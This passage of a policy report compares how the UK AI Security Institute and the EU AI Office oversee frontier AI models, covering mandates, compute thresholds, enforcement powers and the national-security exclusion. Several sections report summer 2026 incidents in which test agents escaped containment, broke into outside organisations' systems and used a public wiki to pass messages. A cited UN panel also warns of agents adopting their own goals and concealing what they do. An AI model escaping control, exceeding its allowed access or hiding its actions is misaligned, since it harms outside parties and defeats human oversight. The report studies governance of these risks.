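The rest of the relationship has to be inferred. The agencies very probably tell AISI in secret what attackers are trying to do with AI, because that would help it design realistic tests. They probably also see results that are too dangerous to publish, since the government lists national security partners among those who receive AISI's findings. There is no public evidence that GCHQ uses AISI's early access to find weaknesses for its own spying, but a developer might still worry that it does, because GCHQ gathers intelligence as well as defending networks.

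AISI may hear less from the operators of essential services than from the security agencies. In March 2026 an MP asked how it received systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Narayan described AISI's cooperation with developers and what it tells departments, but named no channel for a hospital or power company to report to it. AISI could therefore be slow to learn that a model it had studied closely in the laboratory was causing problems in a power station.

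### The argument over the 2025 change of name

When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute, saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could approve systems before they were ready. She also argued that evaluators must be insulated from partnerships with industry.

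Other researchers object to judging a model mainly by its capabilities. According to Rough, they think safety depends on where and how people use a system. A model that passes a laboratory test might still treat patients unfairly in a hospital. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists discrimination and privacy among the main risks of AI, and neither is central to AISI's work.

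Kyle replied that the new name better described what the institute had always done. In *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also said that AISI would study risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

AISI's later work mostly supports Kyle's claim of continuity. Since the change, it has studied how chatbots persuade people, whether they mislead voters and whether they disclose that they are machines. A consortium it supports is distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems pursue their users' goals. AISI has also repeatedly found that safeguards fail, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that it would pass models without proper scrutiny.

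Khlaaf's point about industry is stronger. The government announced the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies AISI tests, on using AI to improve public services and increase growth. Onwurah raised a similar concern in 2026, when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford's case shows how small and closely connected this group of experts is, although it does not involve AISI.

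### Who oversees the evaluator

In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's cyber tests.

AISI detected the incident, stopped the relevant work, investigated itself and published a report. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Later that month it published a study of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved as it did. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* the same month. The two published investigations therefore came from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model.

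Narayan told Parliament that the security practices the NCSC already advised, combined with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. AISI very likely knew of the danger, because in April it had reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating the agent. AISI deserves credit for disclosing the July incident, but no law required it to, and Narayan named no outside body with a duty to check its precautions before the test or its account afterwards.

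MPs provided some scrutiny on 13 October, when they questioned AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, Cat Little, according to the programme for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The committee's formal task is to examine the business department, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. MPs can demand an explanation in public but cannot inspect a test environment. The NCSC has the expertise to inspect one, but it would be inspecting a partner that had relied on its advice.

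## The EU AI Office's mandate over systemic-risk models

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. It can demand access to the most capable models and require their developers to make changes. It works under the AI Act, a 2024 law. Companies have had to follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026.

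### A function of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it in DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and under that department's annual management plan. The AI Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and any mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. The Commission must entrust that work to the Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*.

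In practice, the Office investigates and drafts decisions for the Commission to make. Commissioners are collectively responsible for the Commission's decisions, though they can authorise one commissioner or a senior official to take routine ones. One commissioner normally signs a formal decision for all of them, as Thierry Breton did when the Commission created the Office. A commissioner, rather than the Office's director, would therefore normally sign a decision to fine a developer.

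The responsible commissioner is now Henna Virkkunen, executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen answered for the Office in 2026 when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP), asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. MEPs can question her but cannot dismiss only her, because a vote of censure removes the whole Commission. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

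### How a model comes under the mandate

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such harm must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

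The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The list is broader than AISI's main concerns because it includes manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

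For models that nobody has tested yet, the Act adds a numerical shortcut. Under Article 51, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are the basic calculations a computer performs. Engineers commonly estimate this number as follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it, which gives the factor of 6. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is 20% above the 10²⁵ threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the estimate for the same model would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below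 the threshold.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the parameters used. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need only about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, despite being six times as large as the model in the first example. The legal total is cumulative, so it also includes training after the main run and the production of synthetic training data.

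A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the duty will often arise before training finishes. The provider can argue with its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its computing power. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its classification.

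The Commission can also designate a model that its provider failed to report, or one below the threshold that it considers equally capable or influential. It bases the decision on the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

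Designation matters because training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. AISI found that models also solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power while working on them, which the threshold doesn't count. But to designate a model below the threshold, officials must first learn that it exists and then gather enough evidence. Even above the threshold, they depend heavily on what companies declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, three campaign groups, two MEPs and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about computing power.

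### The argument over the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without proposing a new law. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments that September on an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

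Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the EU had not committed to changing the compute threshold for systemic-risk models, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

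Technical progress makes the right threshold hard to choose. The most advanced models now use far more computing power than those of 2023, which favours a higher threshold if the law is meant to cover only the frontier. But better training methods also let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower it. A higher threshold would let a small team concentrate on fewer models, but the team would also depend more on designation to cover efficient models that fall below it. Designation takes more work than applying a threshold.

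### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exceptions for open-weight models. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU
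- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattacks

None of these duties requires a company to get the Office's approval before releasing a model, so a developer in the EU can release its model and defend its safety work afterwards. In China, a developer has to register its service with the CAC first. The Office can learn about a model early through the notification, but it intervenes only if it decides to.

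The mandate is less certain for accidents inside a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that enforcement was unclear in this case because the Act generally exempts testing before release. That exemption fits poorly with the Act's treatment of loss of control as a systemic risk, since a model can escape before it is released.

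### The Code of Practice

The four duties are broad, and independent experts drew up a Code of Practice to explain how companies can meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic-risk models.

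The signatories' page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 companies in September 2026. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed the safety chapter alone, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. They have the same legal duties for any model the Act covers, and a company outside the Code can expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

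Commitment 8 of the safety chapter also requires providers to assign internal responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, finds that the allocation itself most needs clarification. If a company does this properly, the Office will know whom to question about a dangerous model. However, the company still performs the first assessment of its own product, so the arrangement depends on the Office's ability to challenge the result.

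### The bodies around the Office

Under the AI Act, only the Commission can order the provider of a systemic-risk model to act. Several other bodies also take part in the system, which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls "hybrid".

| Body | Members | Role in systemic risk | Power over the model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Investigates, evaluates and prepares decisions | Yes, as part of the Commission |
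| National authorities | Regulators in the member states | Supervise many products built on models; can ask the Commission to act | No |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advises and coordinates national authorities | No |
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Issues alerts and helps with evaluations | No |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, academics and civil society groups | Gives advice | No |

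The Scientific Panel has the most direct role in detecting dangers. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then designate the model or evaluate it, and may appoint Panel members to help, but it does not have to do either. The Panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

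National governments have a say through the AI Board, which met for the tenth time on 18 November 2026 and approved rules under which members will elect a chair for two years. The Board can discuss how enforcement is going, but it is poorly suited to handling an emergency, as its next meeting was not due until March 2027. The Advisory Forum held its second meeting in the same week as the Board's November meeting and elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company.

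### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave the Office responsibility for more of the products built on AI models. The Office already had powers over an AI system, such as a chatbot, if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The Omnibus made the Office "exclusively competent" for these systems, including when the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also put the Office in charge of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

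For example, OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model it runs on, so the AI Office supervises both. If a recruitment company uses the same model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, a national authority supervises the tool and the Office supervises the model. If a flaw in the model made the tool treat applicants unfairly, the two authorities would need information from each other.

There are exceptions even where one company makes both the model and the system. RGPD's *Article 75* lists AI systems connected to certain regulated products, those in a category that covers critical infrastructure, and some used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A developer that supplied its own model as a safety component for an electricity grid would therefore answer to the Office for the model and to a national authority for the component. This keeps specialists in charge of the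 grid, but it divides responsibility in a sector where a failure could spread quickly.

The Omnibus gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are lawful. The Office must also assess some high-risk systems before they reach the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*, though it can delegate this to approved testing bodies. Much of this work is still to come, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for systems within regulated products, to August 2028.

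ChatGPT also comes under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees a gap between the Commission teams that enforce this law and the AI Act. The AI Act covers how a developer builds a model, while the Digital Services Act covers risks from the service's design and use, such as those to elections and children. According to Uuk's October newsletter, she recommends that the teams connect their assessments and develop a shared list of risks. The Commission could do this without new legislation because both teams work for it.

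### Staff and money

Published figures for the AI Office's size differ. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gave more than 125 staff in six units in May 2026, and Virkkunen told Parliament soon afterwards that there were more than 140. Over 40 of those worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people.

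Three days later, the Commission announced that it was adding 38 people to the Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). In late September, the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit. The new staff may not have started by then, or may have joined other units. If tens of models are above the threshold, a safety unit of 40 has at most a few people per model, and it must also write guidance and develop tests.

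The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The UK's AISI already has more than 100 technical staff, although it does not have to prepare legal cases that can withstand a court challenge.

The Office's founding decision helps explain the shortage. It provided for staffing the Office with officials from elsewhere in DG CNECT and funding it from the Digital Europe Programme, an existing technology fund. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million AISI started with. The comparison is rough, but it probably overstates the Office's relative funding, since the Office also has to fund work that AISI does not do. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI that year.

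### Whether enforcement should leave the Commission

The European Parliament originally proposed a more centralised AI office, but negotiators scaled the idea back to a body inside the Commission, according to a report by the news site Euractiv cited in *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024). The case for an independent agency has since grown stronger in one respect, because the Commission now has to enforce the law against powerful American companies while dealing with the American government on trade and security.

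McNeil reports that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump. The New York Times found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. A commissioner might therefore delay action against a dangerous model to avoid a trade dispute. An agency head with a fixed term and no role in trade policy would have less reason to delay.

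The Office also has the conflict of interest that Britain failed to remove when it broke up DSIT. Its founding decision requires it both to investigate companies and to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. Only two of its six units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", mention safety or rules in their names. According to IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*, the Office's director is responsible for implementing the AI Act and for EU plans to spread AI through the economy. She may be able to balance these aims, but the Office has no separate head of enforcement who could publicly disagree with her.

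Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's political group, said in autumn 2026 that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-changing developments. An independent agency could in principle have simpler procedures and recruit scientists more flexibly. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, credits similar freedom for the institute's early success, but AISI had that freedom while part of a government department, so independence is not the only way to get it.

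In the Commission's favor, Christoph points out that central enforcement avoids a weakness of the EU's data protection law, which authorities in 27 countries enforce with uneven resources. This is a good reason to keep frontier models away from national regulators, but a separate EU agency would have the same advantage. A better argument for the Commission is that it has pursued competition cases against large technology companies for decades and can move staff between the AI Act and the platform law when a case involves both.

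A separate agency would also face a legal obstacle. Since the Meroni judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU's institutions can hand to other bodies. The court relaxed this limit in 2014 by allowing the EU's securities regulator to ban some kinds of trading in an emergency, but only under precise conditions. Deciding whether a model is risky enough to withdraw from the market in 27 countries involves broad political judgement, so opponents could challenge an agency with that power. Creating the agency would also take years of legislation and recruitment, during which the present Office might lose staff.

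The EU's system for approving medicines offers a compromise. The European Medicines Agency assesses a drug, and the Commission decides whether it can be sold. An independent scientific body could similarly assess an AI model and publish its opinion, while the Commission kept the power to act. Officials could still reject the advice for diplomatic reasons, but they would have to defend that choice in public.

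The Scientific Panel is the EU's closest equivalent to such a body, but it relies on the Office for administrative support and has no comparable staff of its own. Giving it a permanent technical team would be quicker than building an agency and would leave the final decision with commissioners whom Parliament can question.

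## How the Commission has used its enforcement powers since August 2026

By early December 2026, the European Commission had publicly used only one of its formal powers over general-purpose AI models, the power to demand information. Its first formal investigation seemed close, as Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models before release.

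### From dialogue to fines

The AI Office starts with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a company's safety work without using legal powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls these talks a "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases the talks cannot resolve.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Reported use by 6 December 2026 |
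|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | None | Ask questions informally | Regular since August 2025 |
| Request for information | 91 | Demand answers and documents | More than 30 companies |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | None |
| Measures | 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine | 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

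Companies must answer the Commission's requests for information. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board first. The implementing rules on EUR-Lex require the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access. They also cover the appointment of independent experts. According to the law firm CMS, the draft rules let the Commission demand access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses), the model's source code,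 its weights (the trained parameters) and access to the computers that host it. Testers can use an API to find out what a customer could do with the model. With the weights, they can also retrain the model to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

Article 93 lets the Commission order three kinds of measure, although the text uses the words "may request" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission can tell a company to meet the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation. It can require a company to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The text does not require an evaluation for this last power, so the harshest measure has fewer written conditions than a milder one. A court would probably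 still expect strong evidence before upholding a recall.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before the Commission requests a measure. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. This is likely to be quicker than a contested order and lets the people who know the model best propose the remedy, but it also lets the company shape the remedy.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for intentional or negligent infringements and for failing to comply with requests. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Act's 7% ceiling is for prohibited AI practices, such as social scoring, although *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle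 rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News, gave it as the maximum for these fines.

Companies have several safeguards. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 18, an authority must state its reasons and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, although it can act sooner in urgent cases. The implementing rules govern how the Commission opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

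### The two incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places the intrusion between May and July. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

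The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the AI Act's Scientific Panel, examined the OpenAI incident in September. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that the immediate lesson is about the neglect of basic cybersecurity. The UN panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents.

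A regulator would need different expertise for each of these problems. It can check for weak cybersecurity by asking how a company isolates its test computers, and most security specialists could judge the answer. To find out whether training has given a model unwanted goals, the regulator would have to study the training and run experiments on the model. Very few people outside the leading companies can do that.

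### From the first requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. He found that the "simple request for information" was more complex than its title suggested, and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties.

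Accounts differ on who received which questions. Euractiv interviewed the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that week. It reported that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and more than 30 companies about copyright. Reuters later reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about safety first and copyright afterwards. Euractiv's account is probably more accurate, because it dates from the week of the requests and fits a later statement by Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier that there were two strands of requests.

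Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

More incidents became public in early September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed receiving the company's incident report. On 11 September, researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language.

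That day, Regnier said in answer to a question at a press briefing that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks, and in extreme cases could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier's remarks had no legal effect on either company.

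On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the AI Act's Scientific Panel. According to the Commission, the experts discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that helps to improve itself. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

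On 9 October, Virkkunen publicly named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests in an interview with the German news agency dpa (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which carried the interview three days later, adds that several Chinese companies also received binding requests, though Virkkunen did not name them.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably received their first formal requests after the August round, but no later than 9 October. In August, Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, and in September the Commission said that it was in close contact with both companies. Constantin reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office sent its requests after judging them insufficient.

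The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that, since 9 October, panel members had contributed questions to the requests about the incidents. In these further questions, the Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

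Both companies replied. When Bloomberg reported in December that formal proceedings were likely, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore not found that either company had broken the law.

### Whether the Act reaches an unreleased model

The companies' strongest defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a company puts the model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the investigation raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. A summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't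 apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

The Act's definitions support Scannell. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied the agent to anyone.

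An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Officials compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Hugging Face intrusion affected some of the company's EU customers.

The comparison is a good argument for changing the law but a weak argument about what it now requires. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but the exemption depends on whether the company has released the model. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned to test its agents on other organisations' live systems.

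Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Providers may also have to notify the Commission under Article 52 before training ends. Virkkunen relied on a similar reading when she told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell advanced models in the EU. The Commission could therefore investigate whether they properly assessed the risks from developing those models, without claiming that the Act governs every laboratory test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strong if the company later releases the model that escaped, because it has direct evidence of a danger it must assess. The argument is much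 weaker if the company never releases the model, because Article 55 would then have to override the exemption.

A model that a company uses only internally, for example to write code or conduct research, raises a similar problem. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, says the rules for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model which writes much of a chatbot's code is essential to that service, or that an agent which breaks into a database of personal information affects people's rights. Both arguments are plausible, but a recital only helps courts interpret the law and cannot create a duty by itself.

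The companies may also object to fines because both incidents happened before the Commission's power to impose them took effect, although the duties already applied to newly released models. The Commission would have a stronger case for penalising failures that continued after that date, or a misleading answer to its questions. It could also require safer practices in future without punishing anyone for the summer's incidents.

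### How far the powers amount to ownership

The AI Office's clearest advantage over Britain's AISI is that companies must answer its questions. When the documents companies provided voluntarily seemed inadequate, it could make a formal request backed by fines. This power helps it notice risks as well as assess them. The Scientific Panel's experts warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, and the Office's question about every breach of containment could reveal some of them. Mätzler reports that the Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which could help it check companies' answers.

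The power to order action is less complete. A recall can stop a company from selling a model in the EU, but it cannot stop an agent that is already running on computers in the United States. The AI Office would need the company, or perhaps the American authorities, to shut the agent down. The Office could still use access to the European market as leverage, for example by requiring a company to isolate its test environments before selling its next model there. That would make future accidents less likely, but the leverage would be weaker over a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal use.

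The formal process has also been slow. The Commission was still assessing replies to its requests four months after its powers took effect, and even longer after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Some delay was reasonable, because the requests were the first of their kind and a careless case could fail in court. The urgent-case exception would let the Commission move faster against a model on sale. But agents can break into a system and spread within hours, so the process so far has been better suited to holding companies to account than to containing an emergency.

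The Commission has been drawing on outside expertise to support its small safety unit. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model, and by September ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Scientific Panel needs only a simple majority to issue an alert, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

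For a model on sale in the EU, the Commission therefore has most of what an owner needs, although it has not yet shown that it can carry out a compulsory evaluation or enforce an order. For an unreleased model, it can ask questions but may lose in court if it tries to do more. November's open letter to EU leaders also called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. An evaluation would be a sensible next step if the companies have since released the models involved or closely related ones. The testing exemption would then be much less of an obstacle, and the Commission would get its own evidence of whether the safeguards had improved.

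## The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has an exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes, which reflects the EU's lack of authority over national intelligence services. The exclusion removes few, if any, frontier models from the AI Office's oversight, but without authority over those services, the Office lacks much of the information it needs to judge the models. The Commission can evaluate a model to learn how much it would help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. It will find it much harder to learn who is trying to do so, because national intelligence services hold most of that knowledge.

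### From the treaty to the Act

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect its members' essential state functions and makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Changing this would require a treaty amendment ratified by every member state. The AI Act therefore had to leave national security to the member states, but EU legislators could choose how broad to make the exclusion.

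The Act's national security exclusion is in Article 2(3). The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* opens with a general rule that the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a government entrusts with the work. A private contractor that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence agency is therefore in the same position as the agency.

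The next paragraph excludes AI systems "where and in so far" they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so the Act can apply to the same software in one government office but not in another.

The last paragraph of the exclusion deals with AI systems that nobody has put on the EU market. For example, a European army might buy reports on satellite images from a company that runs its AI system in the United States. The Act normally applies to foreign systems if people use their output in the EU, but not if they use it only for military, defence or national security purposes.

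Recital 24 bases both the military and the national security exclusions on Article 4(2). For the armed forces, it also cites international law as a better framework for regulating the use of lethal force. For national security, it also cites the operational needs of the work. An earlier draft from Slovenia's presidency of the Council of the EU had justified excluding "military purposes" by international law, according to ECNL (2022), a civil society organisation. International law is a good reason to exclude weapons, because the laws of war bind armies, but it would have been a poor reason to exclude an intelligence agency's translation software. This may be why the final recital justifies the national security exclusion separately.

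### A model sold to the public and to a defence ministry

Under the wording of Article 2(3), a model appears to remain under the AI Office's supervision even after an army starts to use it. The exclusion refers only to "AI systems", whereas the exemptions for scientific research and pre-release testing refer to "AI systems or AI models", so the omission of models seems deliberate. Even if a court decided that "systems" included models, the exclusion would not cover a model on general sale, because such a model would not be exclusively for military or security purposes.

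Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold for systemic risk, and sells access to both the public and a defence ministry. The table applies Article 2(3) and the text of *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu to situations that might follow.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the model to the public and the ministry | Yes, to the model | The company |
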